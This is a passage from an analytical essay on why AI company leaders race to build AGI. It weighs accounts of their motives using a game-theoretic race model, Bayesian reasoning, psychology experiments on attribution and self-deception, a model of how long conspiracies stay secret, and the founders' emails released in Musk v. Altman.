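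These portraits depend heavily on what insiders told Roose. He says on his newsletter's *About* page that his conversations for the book are on background and unattributed by default, so readers often can't tell who is speaking. Many of the people involved have fallen out with one another, and some of them probably held grudges. The book is still valuable as a record. Roose wanted to preserve the history because people in the industry use self-deleting messages and hardly anyone was writing things down.

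Like Cowen, KLCC's *In 'The AGI Chronicles,' Kevin Roose details the feuds* (2026) presents the book as a story of feuds, but WKNO's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026) stresses the leaders' almost religious devotion to their goal.

### Principle and pride at OpenAI

Distrust and rivalry are hard to separate in Amodei's break with OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by To Vima, traced the tension to a San Francisco group house where Amodei lived with his sister Daniela in 2016. Brockman, who knew her from Stripe, often visited. Brockman had already tried and failed to recruit Amodei for OpenAI's founding team, but Amodei joined the company later that year.

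Amodei and Brockman quarreled early on about whether OpenAI might one day sell AGI to governments, or to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei found the idea completely unacceptable, but Brockman did not, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach*, a summary of the Journal's reporting. Later they fought over control of the language models. Amodei also felt he wasn't getting enough recognition and minded missing a meeting with Barack Obama.

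By 2020 Amodei was meeting colleagues privately to tell them what alarmed him. Znews' *Cuộc đối đầu lớn nhất trong giới AI*, a Vietnamese report on Roose's book, says his complaints included the possible sale of AGI and what he saw as misleading accounts of talks with Microsoft.

Amodei seems to have cared both about selling AGI to governments, which is a matter of principle, and about missing a meeting with Obama, which is mostly a matter of status. Znews reports that he considered moving to DeepMind, whose safety research he valued, before Jared Kaplan, a physicist at OpenAI, suggested that the group start its own company. That counts as evidence for principle, because someone who mainly resented being outranked would have gained little by working for Hassabis. But he eventually chose the new company, where he would be in charge.

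Altman and Amodei's dislike for each other has lasted. At a summit in India in February 2026, other leaders held hands for a photograph with Prime Minister Narendra Modi, but the two men raised their fists rather than hold each other's hands. Murgia describes the scene in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* and says that each company thinks it should be the one to develop powerful AI because its rival is flawed. A former Anthropic researcher told her that the rivalry came from hubris, "fear that the next guy will do it even worse", and people believing their own story that they were the good guys.

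### How distrust alone can start a race

Distrust can produce a race even between people who care only about avoiding a catastrophe. Suppose two such people lead companies A and B, which are equally close to AGI. Each leader thinks the chance of catastrophe is 5% if his own company gets there first and 25% if the other does (these numbers are invented).

Each company can slow down or speed up. If both go at the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one speeds up, it wins nine times out of ten. But speeding up leaves less time for safety work, so each company that does so adds five percentage points to the risk, whoever wins.

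The table gives the chance that things go well, in per cent. A's estimate comes first in each pair and B's second.

| | B slows down | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 85, 85 | 72, 88 |
| **A speeds up** | 88, 72 | 75, 75 |

If both slow down, A expects a 15% risk, halfway between 5% if A wins and 25% if B wins. If A speeds up alone, those risks rise to 10% and 30%, but the overall risk falls to 12% because A will probably win.

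So A should speed up if it expects B to slow down. It should also speed up if it expects B to speed up, because 75 is better than 72. B's leader reasons the same way. Both speed up and get 75, although each could have had 85 if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Neither leader in this example is greedy or has a master plan. But they can't both be right about which company is more dangerous. If both companies were in fact equally careful, with a 5% risk each, the race would triple the risk to 15% and achieve nothing.

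The real leaders have behaved roughly as the table predicts. Murgia points out that in September they called for a slower pace but insisted they would keep training new models. People caught in a race they dislike would do that, but so would people who enjoy racing and want to sound responsible, since they gave up nothing by making the call. Two companies that cared only about profit could also face a table of the same shape, so we can infer little about what leaders want from the fact that their companies race.

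### What would change the result

In this example, speeding up always raises a company's chance of winning by 40 percentage points, either from 50 to 90 or from 10 to 50. The leader values that according to how much more dangerous he thinks his rival is. The gap is 20 points here, and 40% of 20 is 8. Speeding up therefore removes 8 points of risk in his eyes and adds 5, a net gain of 3. He speeds up whenever

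0.4 × (rival's risk − own risk) > 5,

which means whenever he thinks the rival is more than 12.5 points more dangerous than he is.

So more trust could stop the race. If each leader estimated the other's risk at 10% instead of 25%, both would slow down without any agreement. Amodei has proposed putting inspectors inside the laboratories, which might help if they found his rivals more careful than he feared, but would make matters worse if they found them less careful.

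Fear of the risks of hurrying could also stop the race. If each company that sped up added ten points to the risk instead of five, neither leader would think speeding up was worthwhile. A bad accident might persuade them that the risk is that high, and the calls for a slowdown did come after the break-ins of summer 2026.

Another remedy is to make sprinting less useful. If each company could see within weeks that the other was speeding up, and could quickly catch up, then sprinting first might raise a company's chance of winning only from 50% to 60%. That would be worth 2 points, less than the 5 points sprinting adds to the risk. A treaty with reliable inspections would go further, because the companies could then only slow down together or speed up together, and both prefer slowing down.

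Agreeing to slow down becomes harder with more companies. If companies A and B slow down and C doesn't, C becomes more likely to win, and A and B may trust C even less than they trust each other. A deal between Anthropic and OpenAI would leave out Meta, Google, SpaceX and the Chinese laboratories.

### Power on loan

Even a leader who trusted all his rivals might not be free to slow down, because most of these men need other people's support to stay in power. A majority shareholder keeps his votes however badly people think of him, but a chief executive whom a board can dismiss has power only while the board is satisfied. A leader's power can also depend on investors, employees or a parent company. If they supported him because they expected rapid progress in AI, he may lose that power by slowing down.

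OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he said he had spent that first evening looking forward to a small, focused AGI research effort, because he had always liked working with researchers most. When two board members asked him the next morning to discuss coming back, he didn't want to at first. Then he thought about the staff, partners and shareholders, and decided he would return if there were new board members.

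OpenAI's board appointed Emmett Shear as interim chief executive. Shear had said that September that he favoured slowing AI down, but he held the job for only about two days. The staff were angry about losing Altman, not about Shear's views on the speed of AI. The episode shows that although the board had the legal right to change the company's direction, it could do little when most employees were ready to leave.

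Amodei has more protection from dismissal, since his co-founders or a trust control key votes at Anthropic. But he needs a great deal of money for chips and data centres, and investors can decline to provide it. *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* quotes Eric Ries, an entrepreneur who has advised Amodei on governance. Ries thinks investors are very powerful because Amodei can't keep raising money unless they are satisfied, and he wonders what will happen when the share price falls.

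Hassabis has depended on Google since 2014. VandeHei writes that selling DeepMind to Google "suffocated him". When Hassabis gave up running the laboratory in August 2026, the work continued under Kavukcuoglu. If Hassabis had refused to race a few years earlier, Google could have found someone else who would.

### Zuckerberg's fear of being late

Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he has little reason to fear dismissal. If that fear kept the leaders competing, he should be the most relaxed of them.

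On the podcast *Access* in September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said it would be very unfortunate if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but he thought building too slowly was the greater risk. If superintelligence came sooner than Meta had planned for, the company would be badly placed for what he considered the most important new technology.

Suppose, as a rough example, that Zuckerberg thinks there is a one in five chance that superintelligence comes early. Building quickly then carries a four in five chance of wasting $200 billion, an average loss of $160 billion, while building slowly carries a one in five chance of being late. Building quickly is therefore the better bet if being late would cost Meta more than $800 billion. Meta was worth well over a trillion dollars at the time, so someone who thought being late could ruin the company could reasonably spend the money even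 if he expected to waste it.

Cowen's argument doesn't describe this reasoning very well. Zuckerberg only has to think that Altman or Amodei would get ahead of Meta, not that they would endanger the world. He was also justifying enormous spending to his shareholders, so he had a reason to make caution sound risky. But his case does show that having power doesn't necessarily make a leader slow down. His power may even have let him take a gamble that a chief executive with a nervous board would have avoided.

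### Whether they had a choice

The founders' complaints about the race are odd, since they chose to enter it and helped create it. Those who started OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI thought the existing developers were dangerous, yet added new competitors. OpenAI began partly because Musk and Altman didn't trust Google with AGI, as their emails from the time show. Amodei and his colleagues started Anthropic because they didn't trust OpenAI, and Musk started xAI after he too had turned against OpenAI.

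The leaders also helped decide what kind of race it would be. In 2017 Amodei wrote "Big Blob of Compute", a memo for OpenAI's staff. According to Znews, he argued that machine intelligence depends mainly on scale. If he was right, companies win by raising more money to buy more chips. Amodei now depends on investors partly because of scaling, a method he did more than almost anyone to promote.

The usual defence of this view is that competition keeps the founders from stopping, even though they chose to start. Anthropic's founders also may not have known they were joining a commercial race. Znews reports that they meant the company to be a safety research laboratory rather than a business that sold products.

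This is a fair defence of what they did in 2021, but it doesn't show that they have no choice today. In February 2026 Anthropic opposed the Pentagon's use of AI for autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance. The Trump administration cut ties with the company, and OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Google followed, as Murgia recounts. Rivals took Anthropic's place, as the view predicts, but the refusal didn't ruin the company. Anthropic went public in November, and WNYC's *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash* describes it as one of the largest companies in the world.

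In the same year, Anthropic weakened its promise to halt or withhold models if it couldn't guarantee proper safety measures in advance. It cited pressure from competitors and its loss of faith in unilateral pledges. But it kept another commitment under much the same pressure, so although competition made both harder to keep, Anthropic's leaders still decided which one was worth keeping. A company that simply wanted to keep building could also have blamed its competitors, so Anthropic's explanation proves little by itself.

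### Whether motives would still matter

If personal distrust drives the race, the leaders would respond most strongly to the people they distrust, even when someone else is further ahead. Amodei would mind losing to Altman more than losing to Hassabis. He would also become easier to deal with if Altman retired, even if OpenAI stayed just as strong.

If rivalry and competition drive the leaders, replacing one should change very little. For example, Google DeepMind should move at about the same speed under Kavukcuoglu as it did under Hassabis. Companies in similar positions should behave alike, however different their leaders are, and leaders should become more cautious once they have a safe lead or secure funding. All the companies should slow down quickly if a government imposed the same limits on all of them and could catch anyone who cheated.

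In that case, whether Altman is a good man would hardly affect the speed of AI development. The two leaders in the table want only what is best for humanity, and they race anyway. People who want AI to slow down would do better to change the rules than to look for more virtuous executives.

But motives would matter again as soon as someone offered the companies an enforceable deal. The leaders in the table would sign it, since they race only because they can't rely on each other. A leader who wanted above all to beat his rivals might refuse, or might sign only if the terms kept him in front. Motives would matter even more if one company won outright, because its leader could then do what he wanted without pressure from competitors.

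## Where the accounts predict different things

Until someone offers the companies an enforceable deal, we have to judge their leaders by what they have already said and done. The best-known facts don't help much. The leaders warn of catastrophe, carry on training new models and spend enormous sums on chips, and each of the four accounts can explain all of this. Evidence is useful only where the accounts lead us to expect different things. They do so on three points:

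- whether a leader says the same things in private as in public
- whether he follows a long-range plan or improvises
- what he gives up when two of his aims conflict

A dagger in the table marks a prediction that other accounts in the same column share. Such a prediction can't help readers choose between the accounts that share it, even if it comes true.

| Account | Private talk | Plan or improvisation | What he gives up |
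|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment of building | Matches public talk†, with more delight in the work | Improvises†, following the most promising research | Money† and rank, to stay near the research |
| Openly stated plan | Matches public talk† | Follows the published steps and announces changes | Money† and speed, when the plan requires it |
| Hidden plan | Reveals a different goal or different steps | Follows steps he has not published | Money† and his public promises, to keep control |
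| Rivalry | Matches public talk† about the danger, with more about beating particular people | Improvises†, following his rivals' moves | Money† and safety promises, to avoid falling behind |

Private letters that match a leader's speeches count against a hidden plan but do little to distinguish between the other three accounts. A leader who builds for enjoyment might drop the talk about humanity among friends, but he may also have come to believe it. The recipient matters too, because a leader with a hidden plan would tell his accomplices but not a new recruit, and a founder writing to a possible investor is still trying to persuade. Letters that contradict the speeches are more informative, because only the hidden-plan account predicts them.

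Improvisation fits both enjoyment and rivalry, but what the leader was reacting to can help distinguish them. Changing course after a surprising research result suggests enjoyment, while doing so the week after a competitor's launch suggests rivalry. Steady conduct fits both kinds of plan, and the only way to distinguish them is to compare the conduct with the published text.

All four accounts are consistent with a leader giving up money, so a small salary or a refused fortune is little help in choosing between them. The exception is the advertising version of the hidden plan, since someone who warns of danger only to make money should not give up much of it. We learn more from what the leader got in exchange for the money.

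### Choices that cost something

Economists infer what people want from the trade-offs they choose, a method they call revealed preference. Suppose a man says he loves the sea. If he rents a flat on the coast that costs 300 euros a month more and adds an hour to his commute, he probably means it. If the flat is cheaper and closer to his office, he might have chosen it even if he didn't care about the sea.

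Most of what AI leaders do is consistent with several motives. Releasing a better model brings in money, keeps the researchers interested, embarrasses a rival and gives the company more say over policy, so a leader with any of the four motives would do it. We can infer a leader's motive from a choice only when different motives would have led to different choices.

Even then, observers have to know what options the leader thought he had and what else the choice gained him. If a company turns down a $200 million contract on principle and the publicity brings in $300 million of other business, anyone who counts only the lost contract will overestimate what the principle cost. A single choice also shows only how a leader ranks two aims, not why. If he gives up money to keep control, he values control more than that amount of money, but he might want control for safety's sake or for his own.

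Other people also learn from some of a leader's choices, and the leader may make them for that reason. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term "costly signals" for statements or actions whose sender will lose money, reputation or political support if he backs down. OpenAI loses nothing today by pledging to forgo superintelligence rather than surrender control. The pledge would become a costly signal if outsiders could tell when OpenAI had broken it and could then penalize the company.

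Other signals have an immediate downside for the sender, and they are informative because that downside is greater for someone who lacks the claimed motive. For example, a careful laboratory that lets in outside inspectors loses some time, while a careless one may lose its reputation. Accepting inspectors is therefore some evidence of care, but only if the inspectors are free to publish what they find. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* cautions that signals can be noisy and can confuse some audiences. A delayed release may look responsible to a regulator but lead an investor to suspect that the model doesn't work.

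### How much one piece of evidence should count

People often argue for their account of someone's motives by pointing out that it predicts some fact, but other accounts may predict the same fact. A likelihood ratio compares two accounts by dividing the probability of the evidence under one by its probability under the other. Multiplying the odds someone gave to the two accounts beforehand by this ratio gives the odds they should hold afterwards.

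The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose someone thinks a leader's warnings are equally likely to be sincere or invented for marketing, and then learns that he gave the same warning before he had a company. She puts the chance of his giving that early warning at 5% if the warnings are marketing, since he had nothing to sell, and at 50% if they are sincere, since plenty of worried people never say so in public. The early warning is ten times as likely if he is sincere, so her odds move from even to 10 to 1 in favor of sincerity.

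Next she learns that he has called for regulation. She estimates an 80% chance that a marketer would do this, since it makes his product sound powerful, and a 60% chance that a sincere man would, allowing for sincere people who distrust governments. The ratio is 80 to 60, or 4 to 3.

| Evidence | Chance if invented for marketing | Chance if sincere | Odds afterwards | Chance that the warnings were invented |
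|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| He warned before he had a company | 5% | 50% | 1 to 10 | about 9% |
| He calls for regulation | 80% | 60% | 2 to 15 | about 12% |

The call for regulation fits the marketing account better, but it barely changes the result, because a sincere person would probably make the same call as a marketer.

The result depends mostly on the 5% figure. It seems reasonable for Amodei, who was discussing the danger seven years before he had a company, but looks too low for Altman, who published his warning only months before he co-founded OpenAI. If the figure for Altman is 25%, the same two pieces of evidence leave a 40% chance that the warnings were invented. The starting point also matters. Someone who began at 9 to 1 in favour of marketing would still give it about a 55% chance. So two people can weigh this evidence correctly and still disagree,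 although both should now be much more inclined to think the warnings were sincere.

Observers can also easily count the same evidence twice. If a leader says the same thing in three interviews in one month, the second and third add almost nothing, because their content was nearly certain after the first. Observers have to estimate how likely each new statement was given what they already knew.

### If two accounts are both partly true

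A leader can fear AI and also notice that his fear helps to sell it, though the example has so far treated the two accounts as rivals. Suppose the observer still sees a 50% chance that the warnings are pure invention. She now gives a 25% chance that the leader is simply sincere and a 25% chance that he is sincere but also uses his warnings as marketing.

The mixed leader was worried before he had a company, so she gives the early warning the same 50% probability for him as for the purely sincere leader. Like the marketer, he has a commercial reason to call for regulation, so she gives that 80%. Multiplying each starting chance by the two probabilities gives 2% for pure invention, 7.5% for pure sincerity and 10% for the mixture. Scaled to add up to 100%, these become about 10%, 38% and 51%.

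The probability that the warnings were made up has fallen from 50% to 10%, much as before, but the probability that marketing plays some part has fallen only from 75% to about 62%. Early warnings are almost no evidence against mixed motives, though they are strong evidence that the warnings weren't purely invented. They therefore can't refute David Sacks, who told the companies to stop pretending that their motives were purely altruistic.

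To tell a leader with mixed motives from a purely sincere one, we would need a case where the two aims conflict, such as a true and important warning that would lose the company customers. The purely sincere leader would give the warning anyway, while the one with mixed motives would hesitate.

Using likelihood ratios makes people state their assumptions, but the result is still subjective because the probabilities come from someone's judgement of how executives behave. Psychologists have found that such judgements go wrong in fairly predictable ways.

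### Mistaking the role for the man

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 psychology students at Duke University a short exam answer about Castro's Cuba that either defended or criticised Castro. Some students learned that the writer had chosen his side, and others that his instructor had assigned it. All then estimated the writer's true opinion of Castro on a scale from 10 (most hostile) to 70 (most favourable).

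When the author could choose which side to argue, the students rated the defender of Castro at 60 and the critic at 17, a gap of about 42 points before rounding. When he had no choice, his essay was almost no evidence of his opinion, so the gap should have nearly vanished. It shrank only to 21 points, with the defender at 44 and the critic at 23.

The students may not have realized that the side was assigned, so Jones and Harris repeated the experiment with speeches for a college debate, where everybody knows that people argue for things they don't believe. Again, about half of the gap remained. The students who read the assigned speeches for Castro understood that the speaker had little choice, since they rated the speaker's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. A third experiment, with recorded speeches about racial segregation, gave a similar result.

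The students may have been less foolish than they seem. Jones and Harris thought the students might have assumed that anyone able to produce such arguments must partly believe them. *Possible Explanations*, a set of teaching notes from Carleton College, raises the objection that the experiment itself may have suggested to students what they could reasonably assume. A student asked to judge a man from his essay may suppose that the essay must be some evidence. The essays also had no real author whose opinion the students could get right or wrong, so although the experiments show how people judge, they can't show how often people are mistaken.

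Running a company partly determines what its leader says in public. Leaders have to sound confident about their product when they are about to sell shares and worried about it when they testify before a Senate committee. We should discount both kinds of statement more than we naturally do. We should also discount their conduct, since most people in their positions would race to build AI too.

A leader's remarks are most informative when the leader's position discourages them. Jones and Harris wrote that we learn most about someone from an opinion that is both unexpected and freely given, since neither habit nor pressure explains it. The students in their experiment seem to have reasoned this way about a debater who was told to defend Castro but wrote a balanced speech. They rated his support for Castro at 33, compared with an average of 41 for debaters who did as they were told. Similarly,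 a chief executive who hedges when his job calls for enthusiasm tells us more than one who gives the expected speech.

The hardest author to judge was the one ordered to defend Castro, because his words suggested that he supported Castro, but his orders could also explain them. In the debate experiment, seven students judged such a speaker without having written a speech themselves. Their estimates of his opinion followed their own opinions of Castro very closely, with a correlation of 0.93. This pattern disappeared among eight others who had first had to write a speech for Castro, though both groups were very small.

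If people assume that executives privately share their own opinions, someone who thinks the danger from AI is nonsense will take Altman's warnings as an act, while someone who is frightened of AI will take the same warnings as sincere.

### How well people know their own reasons

An honest leader may still be wrong about why he builds AI. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed dozens of experiments and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. When asked for their reasons, people give a plausible explanation for such behaviour, much as an onlooker would, rather than reporting something they observed in their own minds.

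In one of the experiments, volunteers took painful electric shocks during a learning task and then agreed to take more. Some heard that the research was very important, while others heard only that the experimenter was curious. The second group had a poor reason for suffering, and they behaved as if they had decided that the shocks didn't hurt much. They learned faster, and their skin reacted less. But when asked, both groups described the shocks as about equally painful, so the second group's answers didn't reveal the change.

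Another experiment, by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, is more worrying for anyone who interviews founders. They had people write essays against their own opinions. As in earlier studies, those who believed they had chosen to do this moved towards the view they had defended. When Bem and McConnell asked them what they had thought a week earlier, these people gave their new opinion and apparently didn't notice that it had changed.

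According to Nisbett and Wilson, people tend to be right about what caused their actions and judgements when the real cause is obvious and sounds like a plausible reason. So a leader can probably report correctly that he moved a launch because a rival had announced one. He is less likely to know how much his dislike of that rival affects his belief that the rival is dangerous, because dislike doesn't sound like a reason for a judgement about safety.

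These experiments mostly changed minor attitudes over minutes or days. A man who has worked towards AGI for thirty years has had far longer to observe himself, and other psychologists have since defended verbal reports as a good source of data. But the results are a reason to prefer what people wrote at the time to what they remember. Hassabis described his 2010 plan in 2026, and Altman said in 2025 that the early OpenAI had no real plan. Both may be sincere, but their present opinions may have changed what they remember.

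This also limits what a leader's private statements can show. If his diary matches his speeches, he probably isn't lying to the public, but he could still be mistaken about himself in both.

### Talking oneself into it

The biologist Robert Trivers suggested that people might come to believe convenient things because liars often give themselves away, while someone who believes his own story has no lie to hide. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, argue that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others.

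That claim about the distant past is hard to test. It is easier to test whether people who have to argue for something come to believe it. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, tested this at four international debating competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random and debaters have 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debaters spoke, the researchers asked them whether certain facts were true and which side would win the same debate in the other rooms, and offered prizes for accuracy. The study included 473 debaters from 58 countries.

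The debaters were more likely to believe a fact if it helped the side they had just been assigned. They were also more confident that their side had the better case. Sides were assigned at random, so the debaters' earlier opinions can't explain the difference. An hour of hearing the other side did not reduce it much, and raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros did not clearly reduce it. More experienced and more successful debaters were less biased about the facts but just as overconfident in their side.

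The effects were modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation, or roughly a fifth of what laboratory experiments had found. When the debaters divided money between charities, the researchers found only weak signs of bias. Debaters who happened to agree with their assigned side got higher scores, which is some evidence that believing a position helps in arguing for it, as Trivers would expect.

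The leaders' theories of what is dangerous tend to suit their own companies, and these results suggest that their jobs could have led them to those theories without any of them lying. The leaders have been arguing their case for years, with far more than 50 euros at stake. The results from the debaters don't prove this, though, because a leader usually chooses his side, as Amodei says he did.

Even a modest bias may matter a great deal. In the example of the two-company race, each leader speeds up if he thinks his rival is more than 12.5 percentage points more dangerous than he is. Suppose an impartial person would put the gap at 10 points, but years of defending his company have led one leader to put it at 15. He would then join a race he would otherwise have avoided, and he would sincerely say that safety required it.

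Scientific American's *Living a Lie* reports that the researcher Hugo Mercier calls the concept of self-deception misleading, since no part of a person deliberately fools another part. He may be right about the word, but the debaters had biased beliefs whether or not we call that self-deception.

One of the main attractions of the hidden-plan account is that it explains why the leaders' arguments are so convenient for them. If ordinary bias also explains this, the convenience is no longer good evidence of concealment, and the hidden-plan account is harder to defend.

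### How long people can keep a secret

Those who doubt the hidden-plan account often say that someone would have talked by now. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to turn this intuition into a calculation. He assumed that the conspirators want to keep the secret, that a single leak from any of them is enough to expose it, and that leaks are rare and independent. The chance of exposure then depends on how many people know, how long they have to keep quiet, and how likely each of them is to leak in a year. If that yearly chance is *p*, the number of people is *N* and the number of years is *t*, the chance of exposure is

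L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N)).

To estimate *p*, Grimes used three scandals that insiders had exposed: the American government's PRISM surveillance programme; the Tuskegee experiment, in which doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated; and the misuse of forensic evidence at the FBI. The PRISM case gave the lowest figure, about four leaks per million people per year. For that case, he counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency as conspirators and assumed the secret had lasted six years. The FBI case, with 500 people, gave a figure 60 times higher.

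He used the lowest figure to favor the conspirators. Even so, to keep the risk of exposure under 5%, no more than about 2,500 people can share a secret for five years, 1,250 for ten years and 125 for a century.

The same formula gives very different results for different versions of the hidden plan. If 5,000 employees of AI companies knew that the fear of catastrophe was fake, the chance of exposure over ten years would be 18% with Grimes's lowest figure for *p* and over 99% with his highest. If ten people shared a plan to seize control, the chance would be between 0.04% and about 2%. "Someone would have talked" is therefore a fair objection to the idea that a whole industry is pretending. It is very weak against the idea that a few founders have an understanding, and it doesn't apply if only one person knows the plan, since nobody else could leak it.

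Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced an equation in the model that is wrong when the number of conspirators changes over time, and maintained that his conclusions held. In PLOS One's *Reader Comments* (2016), the writer Martin Robbins replied to the journal's editor that if a major mathematical error makes no difference to the conclusion, one has to wonder about the method.

The deeper objections concern the three scandals. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) points out that all three came to light, so we can't use them to estimate how many conspiracies never do. Grimes admitted that this might bias his figure, but thought his other assumptions were cautious enough to make up for it.

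Grimes also assumed that everyone in an organisation knows its secrets. For a faked moon landing, he counted all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak, while Hagen thinks a few hundred might have been in a position to reveal it. The men who exposed the three scandals worked in the same institutions as the conspirators but were not part of the conspiracies. They discovered what was going on and objected. An engineer at an AI company could likewise build part of a plan without knowing what it was for.

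Hagen also cites the philosopher David Coady's point that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy. A leader who meant to use AGI to take power would need to hide that intention only until he had the AGI. After that, it might not matter who found out. Leaks also don't always convince people. Rumours and even confessions can circulate for decades without settling anything, and stories about what AI executives say in private haven't settled much either.

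Some features of AI companies should make secrets harder to keep than the formula suggests. Their founders quarrel, their staff leave for competitors, and lawsuits force them to hand over old messages. Grimes counted only leaks from inside, so he left out disclosure through lawsuits. The longer the founders sue one another without a secret plan turning up, the less likely it is that they wrote one down.

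### Success that looks planned

The leaders' success also makes a hidden plan seem more likely than it is. Suppose 64 founders each make six risky decisions, each with an even chance of working out. On average, one founder will get all six right by luck. Few people will write about the other 63, but his biographer will find that every step prepared the next, and readers may well conclude that he foresaw it all.

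OpenAI could have turned from a charity into a business without any plan to get rich or powerful, because it kept running out of money and looking for more. Knowing this outcome makes it easy to see the charity as the first step in such a plan, but we have to ask how likely the same history would be without one.

Suspicion may make patterns easier to see. *Connecting the dots* describes an experiment in which researchers steered some people towards conspiracy theories and others away from them. The first group then saw slightly more patterns in world events, though they were not necessarily wrong to see them. But someone who reads an article about secret plans before looking at Altman's career will probably find it a little more orderly than it was.

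The best protection against hindsight is to look at what leaders wrote before they knew the outcome, and to count the bets that failed as well as those that succeeded. Failures are especially useful for the second column of the table, because when a step goes wrong, a leader with a long-term plan turns to a fallback, while an improviser looks for the next opening.

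## What private letters, diaries and testimony show

Outsiders can read much of what OpenAI's founders wrote before they knew how things would turn out, because one of them, Elon Musk, sued Altman and Brockman in 2024. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million while it was a charity, and he accused the two men of turning it into a business that enriched them. His lawyers obtained emails, text messages and Brockman's private journal, and OpenAI published more messages in its own defence. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation, puts the emails in date order and marks the ones OpenAI chose to release.

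### Altman's proposal in 2015

On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn as much as start-up employees if the project worked.

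Altman's email to Musk contains most of the argument that the companies' published plans share. He wrote it before OpenAI existed, so he didn't make the argument up later to defend a business. But he was writing to a rich man whose help he wanted, and Musk's later emails show how much Musk feared Google. The email may reflect what Altman thought would persuade Musk as much as what had persuaded Altman himself.

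In a June email, Altman proposed that the mission be to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety a "first-class requirement". He suggested five overseers: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. They would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the answer wasn't obvious. By December he had dropped the five overseers, and his draft of the launch statement said that AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few". But the June email shows that he had been comfortable with five men, himself included, making such decisions for everyone.

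Altman also advised holding back an open letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way, and then presenting it as the result of his thinking about "what sort of constraints the world needs". He seems to have really supported regulation, though he wanted to time the letter to suit his project. In May he had told Musk that they would obviously "aggressively support all regulation", and he had no product to protect through regulatory capture.

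Musk also cared about appearances. In November he told Brockman to announce a $1 billion funding commitment, because $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He wrote "This is real" and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide, but his donations came to $38 million.

### Fear of Google, and how open to be

In February 2016 Musk told Brockman and Altman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He wrote that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Both men already worked with him, so he had little reason to feign concern. That April he gave an aide much the same answer for a New York Times reporter, saying that they had created OpenAI so that no single company or person would control AI.

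Ordinary rivalry was also present from the first day. Hours before OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone there "massive counteroffers" and proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Brockman later recorded that the founding team got $100,000 more the day after the launch, and that OpenAI asked them in return to personally promise to ignore other offers.

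By 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who had left Google to lead OpenAI's research, were writing that they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create "an AGI dictatorship". The released emails give no reason for suspecting Hassabis in particular. In online discussions of the archive, one person guessed that they suspected him simply because he ran the only serious laboratory of the time, and another pointed to his skill at Diplomacy, a board game that rewards betraying allies. The founders' fear looks sincere, but it is almost no evidence about Hassabis himself, who had no part in the correspondence.

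OpenAI's critics have most reason to feel misled about openness. In January 2016 someone wrote to Musk that he and his colleagues kept praising open-source AI in interviews, although publishing everything might make the world more dangerous. Within the hour, Sutskever told his co-founders that they should become less open as they got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still right in the short term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied, "Yup".

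OpenAI described this policy in much the same way in public as in private. In March 2016 Brockman drafted a reply to a Wired fact-checker saying that giving research away was best for now but might not be later, and OpenAI's 2018 Charter said that it expected to publish less. But Brockman's draft explained the openness by what would most benefit the world and left out recruitment, a reason given in private.

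### The 2017 fight over control

By the summer of 2017 the founders had concluded they needed far more money. Sutskever reported in June that nearly all progress came from running big experiments quickly, and in July he asked to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 specialised chips to 5,000. He thought AGI might require less than $10 billion of hardware. On 21 July Brockman sent Musk a three-step path: a research nonprofit until the end of the year, a for-profit company for research and hardware from 2018, and then a "Government project (when: ??)".

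On 11 August OpenAI's program beat the best human players in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2. Musk wrote that night that this was "the triggering event" for the next step. Negotiations over who would own and run the new company lasted six weeks. Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between with OpenAI, summarised one conversation with Brockman and Sutskever as seven unanswered questions. The two men's one firm condition was that no single person end up with absolute control of AGI. Musk replied that this was very annoying and that they should go and start a company.

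In an email of 13 September, Musk said he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". Under the plan he described, his control would have lapsed as the board grew to 12 or perhaps 16 members, of whom he would appoint four. He called a quarter of the influence his minimum, and wrote that "we should probably lose" if everyone else they had chosen opposed them.

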